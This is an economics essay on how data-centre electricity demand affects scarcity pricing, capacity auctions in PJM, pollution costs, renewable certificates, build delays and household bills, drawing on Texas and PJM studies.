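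In *Electricity Scarcity Pricing Through Operating Reserves* (2013), Hogan proposed an operating reserve demand curve, which raises the price gradually before a blackout starts. Operators keep some capacity in reserve for sudden failures, and each megawatt of it becomes more valuable as the reserve shrinks. If one more megawatt has a 5% chance of preventing an outage that would cost customers $20,000/MWh, that megawatt is worth $1,000/MWh, and the operator adds roughly that amount to the energy price. ERCOT adopted such a curve in 2014 (Hogan, 2020). The curve still depends on an official estimate of the value of lost load, but it spreads plants' earnings over more hours and gives customers a reason to cut back while there is still time to prevent a blackout.

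Joskow agrees that better scarcity pricing would recover part of the missing money but thinks a capacity requirement is still necessary. He argues that too few customers respond to prices and that some emergency measures, such as lowering the voltage, impose costs that no market price is likely to capture. He gives little weight to the complaint that volatile prices deter investors, because companies build oil and gas facilities despite volatile prices. He is more concerned that regulators will change the rules after a plant is built, especially if the plant depends on a few hours of very high prices.

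Recent events in PJM support his argument. *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* (Graf, 2026), a presentation by PJM's chief economist, describes price swings that make economic sense but put unsustainable stress on the regional agreement behind the market. A capacity market does not protect against this kind of political pressure. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) reports that temporary caps held down the capacity price in the three most recent auctions, and that the last two still bought less capacity than PJM's target.

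The economist Lynne Kiesling argues in *An attempt to remedy the consequences of a distortionary policy with another* (2026) that regulators suppressed demand response by capping prices and keeping most customers on flat rates, and that capacity markets then became necessary to make up for it. Customers want reliability, but PJM buys them a quantity of capacity that administrators have chosen by estimate. Kiesling also cites work by Zuo, Macey and Mays on the penalties for plants that fail to deliver. A severe penalty can bankrupt many owners in one winter storm, while a mild one lets them promise more than they can supply. She would keep capacity markets only as a temporary measure and shrink them as buyers and sellers sign more forward contracts.

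Her historical account is persuasive about flat rates. Borenstein and Bushnell report that only about 4% of US households paid prices that varied with time from 2014 to 2016, and most of those had simple peak and off-peak rates. We can't learn how households would respond to high prices if they never face them. The Texas failure of 2006 is harder for her to explain, because no change in retail rates would have given customers time to react.

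### How much of the argument applies to a data centre?

A data centre differs from the customers on which Cramton and colleagues base their case. It has a real-time meter, and its operator can use software to respond to prices. A large site also has its own connection, so the grid operator can cut it off without blacking out a neighbourhood. In Joskow's ideal market, customers on real-time meters stop buying power when it costs more than it is worth to them, so they never suffer a blackout.

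Cramton and colleagues accept that large customers such as data centres can reveal how much they value reliability, provided the operator is prepared to disconnect them when their suppliers fall short. But they think this helps little, because regulators need the average value for all the customers who can't respond to prices. Regulators can't infer what a household or a hospital would pay from what a data centre would pay.

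Their reply was stronger when responsive customers were a small part of demand. Suppose a region is 2 GW short and contains 5 GW of data centres whose owners would shut them down rather than pay more than $3,000/MWh. At a price slightly above $3,000, the data centres shut down, the shortage ends and nobody else loses power. The market price is then set without an official estimate of the value of lost load. Data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, so a response on this scale is at least physically possible there.

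For data centres to shut down during a shortage, the price must be able to reach $3,000/MWh, and they must pay that hourly price. Under a $1,000 cap, the same data centres would keep running while the operator disconnected homes that value power at $20,000/MWh. Each megawatt-hour that went to a data centre instead of those homes would waste at least $17,000. A data centre with a real-time meter but a flat tariff saves only the flat rate by stopping.

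The example also assumes that computing is worth less than household power. If data centres would pay $30,000/MWh to keep running, they could push the price well above what power is worth to customers who can't leave the market. Regulators would then still need a price cap, and would have to estimate the value of lost load to set it.

Sudden failures also remain a problem, because no auction clears within seconds. A data centre can therefore help in such an emergency only if its owner has agreed in advance to automatic disconnection. The grid must also withstand the sudden drop in demand when data centres disconnect, which was a problem in Northern Virginia in July 2026.

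The case for administered reliability therefore holds for households but is weak for a data centre that would rather stop than pay for backup capacity. Regulators have no efficiency reason to buy that capacity on its behalf. PJM has proposed a version of this idea, called "Differential Reliability". According to E&E News' *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*, PJM would stop aiming for equal reliability for everyone, and customers or states that pay for less new supply could face more power cuts in an emergency. Kiesling considers this perhaps the most consequential part of PJM's proposals, and says large data centres are among the loads that may be flexible enough to take part.

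### Two errors in the retail price

Shortages affect a few dozen hours a year, but most customers pay a price that differs from the cost of serving them in the other hours too. Charging for the wires through the price of each unit makes electricity too expensive, while leaving out the damage from pollution makes it too cheap. Borenstein and Bushnell measured both errors for US homes from 2014 to 2016 using social marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit plus the damage from the pollution it causes.

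On average, households paid 11.49 cents for one more kilowatt-hour. Supplying it cost 3.72 cents and the pollution did 6.21 cents of damage, so the full cost to society, or social marginal cost, was 9.93 cents. The price was about three times the supply cost but only 1.56 cents above the social marginal cost.

Charging more than the cost of supply and leaving pollution unpriced are errors that offset each other, largely by luck. Borenstein and Bushnell estimate that mispricing wasted about half a cent of value per kilowatt-hour. The waste would be 2.3 cents if generation caused no pollution and rates stayed the same, or 2.7 cents if regulators cut the price to the cost of supply and left pollution unpriced. Correcting only one error would therefore waste about five times as much as leaving both in place.

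The gap between price and social marginal cost varies by place and by hour. In California, the price is far above social marginal cost because rates are high and the plants that meet extra demand are fairly clean. In parts of the Dakotas, Nebraska and Minnesota, the price is well below it because supply is cheap but coal plants do a lot of damage. In Texas, the wholesale price averaged about $28/MWh and exceeded $40 for only about a tenth of the power sold, but it peaked above $4,700. A flat household rate of around $115/MWh is therefore too high in most hours and far too low in a few.

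California's three big investor-owned utilities account for 8% of the country's residential electricity but 31% of the waste from mispricing. Nationwide, setting the average price at the wrong level causes 57% to 62% of the waste if customers respond equally to hourly and lasting price changes, and about 77% if they respond more to lasting ones, as most studies suggest.

The main objection to these estimates is that they measure short-run cost at a time when much of the country had spare generating capacity. Borenstein and Bushnell exclude capacity payments, which made up 23% of wholesale costs in PJM in 2015, because one more kilowatt-hour doesn't require a new plant. Leaving them out is reasonable for a household deciding whether to run the dryer, but much less so for a 500 MW campus that will run for decades in a region short of capacity, because the relevant cost then includes the plants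 and lines built to serve it.

The result also depends on the assumed damage from carbon dioxide, $50 a ton. A gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tons per MWh, so assuming $100 a ton instead would add about $20/MWh to the cost of an extra unit from gas. On average, price exceeds social marginal cost by only $15.60/MWh, so this change alone would turn an overcharge into an undercharge.

Borenstein and Bushnell did not study commercial or industrial rates, and data centres, unlike households, may well pay less than the social marginal cost of their electricity. Industrial customers paid an average of 8.62 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, less than the social marginal cost of 9.93 cents that the two economists found for homes a decade earlier. The comparison is rough, because fuel costs and emissions have changed and large sites lose less power on local wires. Many large customers also pay a demand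 charge based on their own highest use, which encourages them to flatten their demand whether or not the grid is short of power at that moment. Still, a customer that pays a smaller share of the fixed costs is overcharged less, so less of the pollution it doesn't pay for is offset.

### The cost of pollution

Burning fuel to generate electricity harms people who neither buy nor sell it, and plant owners in most states pay nothing for their carbon emissions. Buyers therefore use some power that is worth less to them than its full cost. A charge equal to the damage would correct this, and users who valued the power at more than its full cost would still buy it.

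*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) uses a model of US power plants to compare their output with and without data centres. The April 2026 draft, by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the University of California, Davis, estimates that data centres were adding 5 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month by 2025. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how heavily data centres use their capacity. At $51 of damage per ton, that is $3 billion to $9.7 billion a year.

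The damage from a single site depends on which plants respond to its demand. If gas plants supplied all the power for a steady 100 MW data centre, the damage at $51 a ton would be about $18 million a year. Coal plants emit roughly a ton per MWh, so if they supplied the power instead, the damage would be about $45 million a year, slightly more than the site's whole energy bill at the prices in the earlier worked example. Kay and colleagues find that gas meets nearly all the additional demand in New England and California, while coal plays a large role in much of the upper Midwest.

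In their middle scenario for 2028, data centres add more than 20 million tons of carbon dioxide a month. That would do about $12 billion of damage a year if each ton does $51 of harm, or $43 billion at a higher estimate of $185 a ton. If owners keep old coal plants open to meet the demand, electricity prices rise less but emissions rise more. The estimates leave out generators on data-centre sites, which often pollute more than plants on the grid.

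The April model held power flows between regions fixed, so it assumed that plants in a data centre's own region always met its demand. In October 2026, Kay and colleagues released a revised model that lets regions trade power. Trade changes which plants meet a data centre's demand, so the range of 5 to 16 million tons is best read as an order of magnitude.

It also covers only carbon dioxide. In regions with many coal plants, Borenstein and Bushnell found that sulphur dioxide did at least as much damage as carbon dioxide. *Measuring the impact of data centers in the United States economy*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that greenhouse gases and air pollution from the electricity used by about 2,800 data centres caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. Sites in Texas and Virginia accounted for 30% of it.

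A carbon charge on electricity can still do harm where retail prices are already too high. Borenstein and Bushnell point out that household rates already exceed social marginal cost in most of the states with a carbon price on power, which are California and a group in the Northeast. Passing the charge on to those households raises their price further above the efficient level. But in the wholesale market, the charge makes coal plants more expensive to run than cleaner ones, and they expect that benefit to be substantial. Regulators could keep this benefit and protect households by recovering more of the cost of the wires through fixed charges.

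### What clean-energy certificates change

Large technology companies often say they already deal with their emissions by buying as much renewable energy as they use. Many do so with renewable energy certificates. The owner of a wind or solar farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour the farm generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. A company that buys enough certificates to match its yearly consumption can call itself 100% renewable.

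*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) calls the problem with this accounting a timing wedge, the gap between when a company uses power and when its renewable suppliers generate it. For example, a data centre that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 2,400 MWh a day. It might buy certificates from a solar farm that produces 400 MW for six hours a day and nothing for the other 18. The farm also generates 2,400 MWh a day, so the certificates match the data centre's total use. But the data centre uses only 600 MWh during those six hours, so other plants have to supply the remaining 1,800 MWh.

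The effect on emissions depends on whether the farm would have existed without the purchase. If it would, the certificate only changes who may claim its output, and other plants have to generate an additional 2,400 MWh a day for the data centre. If the purchase caused someone to build the farm, its spare 1,800 MWh replaces other generation in the middle of the day. If gas plants then run less at midday and equally dirty ones run more at night, the two effects cancel out and annual matching works as advertised. This is the best defence of certificates, but it fails if coal plants supply the power at night, in which case net emissions would rise by about 1,080 tons a day. It also fails if the region already has more solar power at midday than it can use.

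Golden and colleagues modelled how much new renewable capacity each kind of purchase would add. Certificates sold separately from the power add almost none. A power purchase agreement, in which a company commits to buying a plant's output over a long period, adds more because it makes the owner's income more predictable and the plant easier to finance. Renewable plants with storage at the data centre add the most. They remove the owner's revenue risk and can also supply the site after dark.

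They then tested for effects on the grid by comparing areas near AI companies' data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large language models. Around the releases, nearby fossil-fuel generation rose by hundreds of gigawatt-hours, and outages increased by the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 a year. Wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected zone of PJM. At data centres with their own generation, the effect on power quality was reversed.

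These results provide limited evidence about certificates. Companies rarely disclose where and when they train a model, and Golden and colleagues had verified training details for only four models, so they relied mainly on release dates. A release may coincide with other growth at the same site. The comparison also tests AI demand's effect on the grid without separating companies that buy certificates from those that don't. The reversal at sites with their own generation supports one part of the theoretical model, but the finding that certificates add almost no new plants still rests on theory.

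Certificates also don't change what a data centre pays for power in each hour. A company that matches certificates to its total electricity use over a year gets no credit for moving a training run from night to afternoon. If coal plants supplied the extra power at night and gas plants supplied it in the afternoon, a carbon charge of $51 a ton would add about $30/MWh more to the cost of night power than to the cost of afternoon power.

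## Why is new supply slow to follow demand?

Boiteux's peak-load rule relies on high prices to attract new plants, but it leaves out how long they take to build. A data centre can open years before a plant or power line planned at the same time. In the meantime, a high price mostly raises the income of existing plants.

The table compares typical times in the United States. The figures for data centres, permits and grid connections come from the State of New Jersey. The figure for power lines comes from *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* (Millican, Arent and Sandalow, 2026), a commentary from Columbia University's energy policy centre.

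| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Build a data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| Plan and permit a conventional power plant | At least 3.5 years |
| Plan and permit a wind, solar or battery project | 2 to 8 years |
| Obtain a grid connection agreement for a gas plant in PJM | 7.4 years on average |
| Receive a large gas turbine ordered in 2026 | About 3 to 5 years |
| Plan, permit and build a transmission line | About 10 years |

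Some of these steps overlap, so the total time is shorter than their sum. Even so, utility plans from 2025 implied that an efficient gas plant would take at least five years to bring into operation, compared with a 2023 estimate of 40 to 54 months.

### Queues, turbines and power lines

A new power plant changes the flow of power on distant lines, so the grid operator studies each project before letting it connect. PJM used to study projects one at a time, in order of application. Many were speculative, as many data centre requests are today, and the volume of applications overwhelmed the process. PJM now studies projects in groups and requires deposits that rise at each stage. The first full group, in April 2026, drew applications from 811 projects with 220 GW of capacity, well above the region's forecast summer peak demand of 156 GW for that year.

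The average of 7.4 years largely reflects the old process, so newer projects may connect sooner. But a connection agreement does not guarantee that a plant will be built. Among projects whose developers asked PJM for more time between 2023 and 2025, 29% had trouble with state or local permits and 23% with supply chains, according to the State of New Jersey.

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. In August 2026, Jaffe (2026) put their backlogs at 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi. In one quarter, GE Vernova shipped 3 GW and signed orders and reservations for 20 GW. At that rate of shipment, it would need almost ten years to clear its backlog, so it must expand production to meet its 2031 delivery dates. Siemens Energy was quoting delivery times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company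 expands manufacturing*).

Turbine makers are expanding cautiously because they fear repeating earlier cycles of overinvestment. Like the builders of power plants, they have to judge whether demand will last. Siemens Energy's executives think it could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). High prices have also brought in a competitor. Ansaldo Energia, an Italian manufacturer, has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

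The shortage also raises the electricity price at which a new plant pays for itself. Efficient gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost between $1,116 and $1,427 per kilowatt of capacity. By early 2026, some estimates for newly planned plants had reached about $3,000 per kilowatt. In the earlier example, doubling the cost of capacity would raise the margin investors need in each scarce hour from $800 to $1,600/MWh. A price that is high by past standards may therefore still be too low to justify building a plant.

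Transmission lines take longest because a route crosses many properties and often several states, and the federal government has little authority to approve it over local objections. Millican and colleagues report that construction of new high-voltage lines has fallen to about 20% of its early-2010s level. Since 2019, producer prices have risen 89% for transformers and 152% for wire and cable.

Existing lines can often carry more power. Utilities can nearly double a line's capacity within months by replacing the old wires with advanced ones on the same towers. They can also measure the weather along a line and allow more power through when wind or cold air keeps it cool. This reduced congestion by up to 65% on the lines where PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, tried it. Millican and colleagues blame the slow uptake on regulation. Utilities earn a return of about 9% to 10% on the equity they invest,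 so an expensive new line earns them more than a cheap improvement to an old one.

### Deciding before the demand arrives

Planners have to commit to power plants and lines before the customers exist, so they begin with a load forecast. PJM, a grid operator, estimates peak demand in each zone from weather, economic growth and the equipment people own, then adds large projects that utilities report. It now treats a project of 50 MW or more as firm only if the developer has committed money and has a service, construction or long-term supply commitment.

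PJM then feeds the forecast into a reliability model, which simulates 40,300 possible years using plant failure rates and 31 years of weather records. Its staff raise the amount of spare capacity until the simulated grid meets the one-day-in-ten-years target. That amount determines how much capacity the auction tries to buy.

Power also has to reach customers. In a transmission study, engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network, remove each line or transformer in turn, and calculate the flow on the rest. If a failure would overload a line slightly, better wires may be enough, but a severe overload may require a second circuit or a new route.

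Regulators usually let the owner of a line recover its cost from all users over several decades. The yearly charge follows the formula for a fixed-rate mortgage:

yearly charge = cost × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the rate of return and n is the number of years. At 8% over 40 years, a line that costs $1 billion to build costs customers about $84 million a year, or $3.4 billion in total.

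### Building too much or too little

If a utility builds that line for a 1,000 MW data centre that never opens, or that closes after ten years, other customers go on paying $84 million a year for a line that few of them need. The industry calls such a plant or line a stranded asset. The loss depends on the location, because other users may need a line near a growing city but probably won't need one that leads only to an abandoned site.

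Now suppose the data centre opens but the utility has built too little, and the region is 1,000 MW short for ten hours a year. If lost power costs customers $20,000/MWh, the blackouts cost them $200 million a year, more than twice the yearly cost of the idle line. But the blackouts end when someone builds the missing capacity, whereas customers may pay for the line for 40 years. The utility could also prevent the blackouts by making the data centre wait, but the value of the computing it would have done in that time would be lost.

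Forecasts of large loads in PJM were too low in some zones and too high in others in summer 2025. Large loads exceeded the forecast by 14% in northern Illinois and by 12% in Dominion's zone, while the large loads forecast in three other zones did not appear, according to the State of New Jersey.

Customers usually bear the cost of unneeded power lines, and of unneeded plants that a monopoly utility builds with its regulator's approval. Where plant owners compete, investors bear the cost. In PJM's auctions for mid-2025 to mid-2028, 96.3% of the capacity sold before it had started operating relied on market revenue. Leaving the risk with investors protects customers from paying for unneeded plants, but it also gives investors a reason to hold back.

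### Why investors hold back

The consultancy Brattle estimated what a new gas plant would need from PJM's capacity market in 2028. The State of New Jersey reports that Brattle's long-run estimates ran from roughly $200 to $500 per MW-day. Brattle also estimated that an investor who has to build at today's high cost, but expects cheaper plants to set the price in later years, would need between $633 and $3,040 per MW-day at the start. PJM's auction fixes the price for only one year, so it offers little protection against a later fall in prices.

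Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, model how investment can fade while demand keeps growing. Their starting point resembles Texas, with a wholesale price of $30/MWh, 55 GW of ordinary demand and 8 GW of data-centre demand. At a constant price, ordinary demand would grow by 3% a year and data-centre demand by an average of 6 GW a year. The actual price is whatever makes total demand equal capacity:

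I × F₁(P) + X × F₂(P) = S

I is the electricity ordinary customers would use at $30/MWh, X is what data centres would use at that price, and S is capacity. F₁ and F₂ are the shares of I and X that remain at price P. Data centres respond less to price than ordinary customers do. At $50/MWh, data centres use 69% of what they would at $30, while ordinary customers use half.

New data centres and plants arrive at random times. An investor chooses how much effort to put into building so as to maximise expected revenue minus the cost of that effort over six years. More effort costs more but makes a plant likely to be finished sooner. The best level of effort depends on how much one more finished plant would add to future revenue. If it would add nothing, the investor stops building.

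In the model, a single investor owns all the capacity, so an extra plant can reduce that investor's total revenue. At the starting point, the model's equations imply that another 100 MW would earn about $3,000 an hour but lower the price by 6.6 cents/MWh, which would reduce revenue from the other 63,000 MW by about $4,200 an hour. Crosier and colleagues call this revenue cannibalisation. As demand grows and the price rises, building starts to pay, but each new plant reduces the incentive to build the next. In their simulations, the investor's effort declines while data centres are still arriving, and the price reaches about $46 to $49/MWh after six years.

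Much of that increase comes from the assumption of a single owner. A newcomer with no other plants would collect the $3,000 an hour and leave rivals to bear the $4,200 loss. When Crosier and colleagues instead let plants arrive at rates based on 2015–2025 data, about 5.8 GW a year in total, the average price after six years was only about $33. They leave competition between owners to later work. The model's six-year limit also discourages building, since a plant finished in year five earns almost nothing before the model ends, though a real plant could run for decades.

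The investor in the model also cares only about the average outcome, so the results don't show how much a dislike of risk would reduce investment. Brattle's figures are better evidence that investors demand more when they expect high prices to be temporary. The model does give a sound reason why a company that already owns many plants might build slowly. Even a newcomer must consider that other companies' plants may lower the price.

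### What 38.9 GW would require in Texas

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, set aside investors' reluctance and modelled which plants, batteries and lines would minimise the combined cost of investment and operation on the Texas grid. They added 371 existing, unfinished and planned data-centre projects to the model, which would total 38.9 GW by 2030 and run at about 90% of capacity. They then simulated May to October in three-hour steps, using the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023.

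Before adding all the projects, they placed the same new load at each of six locations to test how much location matters. With no new plants or lines, 5 GW at Houston left about 35 GWh of demand unserved over the season, less than 0.2% of what the new load would use. At Childress, a small town in the Texas Panhandle, it left 18,700 GWh unserved, or about 95%. Even a tenth of the load was too much for the lines around Childress.

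Once the model could add enough capacity to serve the load, 5 GW of new demand raised the average wholesale price across Texas by $4.10 to $4.60/MWh, wherever it was located. A statewide average price would therefore give a developer almost no reason to choose Houston over Childress, and only local prices or connection charges could provide one.

If nothing were built to meet the full 38.9 GW, the shortfall would equal 9.5% to 13.4% of the demand served. The table compares three ways of meeting the demand, with results averaged over the five weather years. The last column shows the number of three-hour intervals, out of 1,464, in which the price somewhere in Texas exceeded the market's $5,000/MWh cap.

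| What the model could build | Yearly investment | New lines | New batteries | Intervals above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and batteries, with gas only at existing gas sites | $16.7 billion | None | 77.9 GW | 136 to 407 |
| The same, plus lines | $4.54 billion | 27.2 GW | 0.05 GW | 1 to 3 |
| Lines, and gas plants at data-centre sites too | About $4.3 billion | 5.4 GW | None | 1 to 3 |

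Planning lines together with plants cuts yearly investment by 73% compared with planning plants alone. When only plants are planned, about a third of the data-centre load is in places where the model can't add gas plants. Once the lines to those places are full, the model has to rely on local wind, solar and large numbers of batteries, which cost much more than bringing in power from elsewhere on a new line.

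The saving from new lines depends on where developers can put gas plants. When Zhou and colleagues allowed them beside the data centres, new lines changed the cost by at most 5.4%. Lines and local plants are largely substitutes, and the choice between them is sensitive to cost. In the 2023 weather year, when local gas plants cost 50% more, the model built 26.5 GW of lines, almost as much as when it couldn't use those sites.

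The 73% is also probably too high, because the planning model uses a very low cost for lines, $0.14 billion a year for 2023. A separate study of the network, which simulated the failure of individual lines, estimated that the necessary upgrades would cost $32.4 billion, or $2.72 billion a year over 40 years. At that price, the plan with lines would cost roughly $7.1 billion a year, still less than half the cost of the plan without them.

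Zhou and colleagues then estimated the effect on households in the 2023 weather year, under the plan with lines and gas only at existing sites. The average wholesale price rose from $26.43 to $37.67/MWh, which adds 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The network upgrades add another 0.52 cents. Texas divides such costs according to customers' demand at the highest peak in each of four summer months, so data centres would pay about $0.82 billion of the $2.72 billion annual cost and other customers the rest. The total increase is 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

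Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase, so charging data centres for every new line would remove less than a third of it. Building gas plants beside the data centres would do more, reducing the total to 0.92 cents, mainly by limiting the rise in wholesale prices.

These are estimates for the peak season, not forecasts of yearly bills. The total ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather year, and it depends even more on how the market prices scarcity. When Zhou and colleagues included ERCOT's reserve-pricing rule in the simulation, the wholesale part alone ranged from 0.81 to 2.89 cents. The simulation leaves out winter, when Texas had its worst recent blackouts.

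The main result assumes that every announced project is built, which is unlikely. But the price effect shrinks less than the load does. If only a quarter of the load is added, the wholesale part of the effect is still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for the full load.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes perfect foresight and allows everything to be built by 2030. The plan that includes new lines adds an average of 35.5 GW of generating capacity, with no delays for turbines, permits or a place in the queue. If data centres arrive on schedule and the plants don't, prices could rise more than they do in the model. If grid companies make the data centres wait for the plants, the extra cost to households will come later.

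### Generating power on site

Some developers respond to the delay by building a power plant at the data centre. This avoids the wait for a transmission line and, if the site stays off the grid, the grid-connection queue. The plant still requires a gas supply, permits and equipment. Developers who can't get a large turbine may use smaller turbines or engines, which generally burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

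An isolated site also needs more spare capacity than one on the grid, where hundreds of plants back each other up. Suppose a 100 MW data centre installs six gas units of 25 MW each. Four meet the full demand, one covers a breakdown and one allows for maintenance. If the units cost $2,000 per kilowatt, the total is $300 million, or about $31 million a year at 8% over 20 years. A site that runs at 90% of capacity uses 788,400 MWh a year, so the equipment costs about $39/MWh. With another $40/MWh for fuel and maintenance, the power costs about $79/MWh.

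That is about twice the wholesale price in the Texas simulation with data centres, but slightly less than the $86/MWh that US industrial customers paid on average in 2025. The retail comparison makes on-site power look better than it is for the system as a whole, because part of the retail price pays for wires that already exist. When a customer leaves the grid, other customers have to cover its share of that cost.

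A developer may pay more for electricity to open sooner. If grid power would cost $50/MWh, on-site power at $79 adds about $23 million a year. Over 20 years, that extra cost is equivalent to about $225 million paid upfront. Opening three years earlier would cover it if the data centre earned at least $87 million a year in those three years, after its other costs.

A plant beside a data centre can also stay connected to the grid, as the local gas plants in the Texas simulation do. It then needs fewer spare units, because other plants can cover its breakdowns, and it can sell power when the data centre uses less. For 5 GW at Childress in the 2023 weather year, this was the cheapest option, at $0.64 billion a year, compared with $0.73 billion for expanding plants and lines together. Relying on renewables, batteries and gas at existing sites, without new lines, cost $3.15 billion and still left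 some demand unserved. A local plant can therefore be efficient where the lines are full, but cutting the site off from the grid usually makes sense only if it saves enough time.

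## What happened to capacity prices in the largest US power market?

PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people, is the clearest test so far of how a power market responds when data-centre demand grows faster than companies can build plants. The price of capacity rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per MW-day in the auction for the year starting in June 2025. It would have risen much further in the next three auctions without PJM's price cap. Buyers have committed to paying far more for capacity, but very little new supply has followed.

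### How the auction works

PJM buys capacity for delivery years that run from June to May. It starts with a forecast of peak demand, which for 2028/29 was about 166,000 MW. Its reliability model then indicated that the region needed 20% more installed capacity than that, or about 199,000 MW. But plants break down, fuel runs short and the sun sets, so PJM counts each plant only at the output it expects in the hours when a shortage is most likely. This step is called accreditation, and on average it credits a plant with about 78% of its rated output. The result is the reliability requirement, the amount the region needs:

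forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation = 166,000 × 1.20 × 0.783 ≈ 156,000 MW

PJM bids for this capacity on utilities' behalf, using a demand curve that sets the most it will pay for each quantity. The price on the curve is highest when the region is short of capacity and falls as capacity exceeds the requirement, because each extra megawatt then prevents fewer blackouts.

As in the energy auction, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays them all the same price. The price can be higher in areas with weak transmission links to the rest of the region. PJM stops accepting offers when the next one is above the demand curve. In the latest auction, it limited how much existing plants could ask for, to keep the largest sellers from driving up the price. Some utilities opt out of the auction and supply their own customers.

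The table gives the results in accredited megawatts, mostly from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column is the accepted capacity multiplied by its price.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Temporary cap | PJM's simulated price without the cap | Reserve margin (target) | Shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | None | n/a | 20.4% (17.7%) | None | $2.2 billion |
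| 2025/26 | $269.92 | None | n/a | 18.5% (17.8%) | None | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 18.9% (18.6%) | None | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,517 MW | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831 MW | $16.4 billion |

RTO Insider put the 2027/28 shortfall at 6,623 MW. PJM's figure is lower because it subtracts 106.5 MW for customers who had committed to using less when prices are high.

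The 2024/25 price was unusually low. In the six auctions before it, prices ranged from $34 to $165, so the latest price is about twice the top of that range. Still, the ninefold rise in 2025/26 was out of proportion to the change in supplies, as the region's reserves fell from 2.7 percentage points above target to 0.7 points above it.

### Why a little demand changes every price

At $325 a day, one megawatt of capacity costs $118,625 a year. For a customer with constant demand, that adds $13.54 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, compared with $1.21 in 2024/25.

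Multiplying $118,625 by the 138,318 MW that PJM accepted gives the total of $16.4 billion. Not all of that is new spending by customers, because some utilities own plants or signed earlier contracts at a fixed price. But a modest amount of new demand can be expensive for everyone else, because the higher price applies to every megawatt. Suppose 1,000 MW of new demand raises the price from $200 to $225 per MW-day. The new buyers pay about $82 million a year for their own capacity. Buyers of the other 138,000 MW pay an extra $1.26 billion a year, mostly for plants that already existed.

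That transfer to plant owners can still be useful if it persuades them to keep old plants open or investors to build new ones. For 2028/29, new plants and upgrades to existing ones added 525 MW, less than 0.4% of what PJM bought. Total supply offered rose by 3,447 MW, but mostly because PJM changed its accreditation of existing plants and more of their owners took part.

### How much of the increase is due to data centres?

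The usual figures for data centres' effect on capacity costs come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It recalculates each auction without data centres in the demand forecast, then compares the total cost with the actual one. According to its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction. Over four auctions they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total.

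Data-centre demand in PJM's forecasts grew from 7,927 MW for 2025/26 to 21,470 MW for 2028/29, when it made up about 13% of the forecast peak. Removing about 7,300 MW from the forecast, roughly a third of the data-centre total, would have closed the latest shortfall. Data-centre demand was therefore large enough to turn a comfortable surplus into a shortage.

The cost attributed to data centres has fallen as their demand has grown, from an average of about $8.3 billion in the first two auctions to about $6.4 billion in the last two. This is probably because the price cap came with a minimum price. In 2028/29 the price had to be between $175 and $325. If the monitor's recalculation respected both limits, no change in demand could have altered the total by more than about $7.6 billion, and the monitor attributed $6.3 billion, most of that maximum, to data centres. The recent dollar figures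 may therefore understate data centres' share of the scarcity.

The calculation also keeps supply fixed. Without data centres, lower prices would probably have led more owners to close old plants, which would have reduced the saving. The estimate is therefore probably too high on this count, but nobody has measured by how much.

Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost for 2027/28 to data centres that had not yet been built. Across the first three auctions, it attributed $21.3 billion of the $47.2 billion in total capacity costs to such data centres.

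That split shows how much customers are paying based on a forecast. If the planned data centres don't open, those customers will have paid a shortage price even though no shortage occurred. The split is little evidence of the relative merits of old and new sites. The 2027/28 forecast included about 4,000 MW of data-centre demand that was already part of the region's normal consumption. Removing it would have left the region short and the price at the cap, but so would removing any other 4,000 MW, including the demand from homes in a medium-sized state.

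Capacity is only part of the cost of wholesale power. In its August 2026 report, Monitoring Analytics put the total at $116.53/MWh for January to July, up from $79.57 a year earlier. Data centres' effect on capacity prices accounted for $10.48 of the 2026 total. The energy component rose by about $24, partly because of a severe winter storm in January.

Some of the rise in energy prices came from PJM's software. When the flow on a line exceeds the line's limit, the software can set the price of using that line at a penalty rate, normally $2,000/MWh. PJM often entered a limit about 5% below the line's rating, which triggered the penalty earlier. The penalties accounted for $9.43 of the $20.79 increase in the average real-time price in the first half of 2026, more than fuel did. Monitoring Analytics considers about 94% of the penalties that resulted from reduced limits to be mistakes. Data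 centres can add to the flow on crowded lines, so they may have contributed to some of this increase, but the monitor's $10.48 doesn't include it.

### Is the scarcity real?

PJM says high prices reflect a real shortage. When it announced the latest results, its chief executive, David Mills, said that demand was still growing faster than supply (PJM (2026)). PJM blames the 2027/28 shortfall on data centres and on delays in the global supply chain. The monitor doesn't dispute that data centres have made capacity scarce, but it objects to making all customers pay the resulting price.

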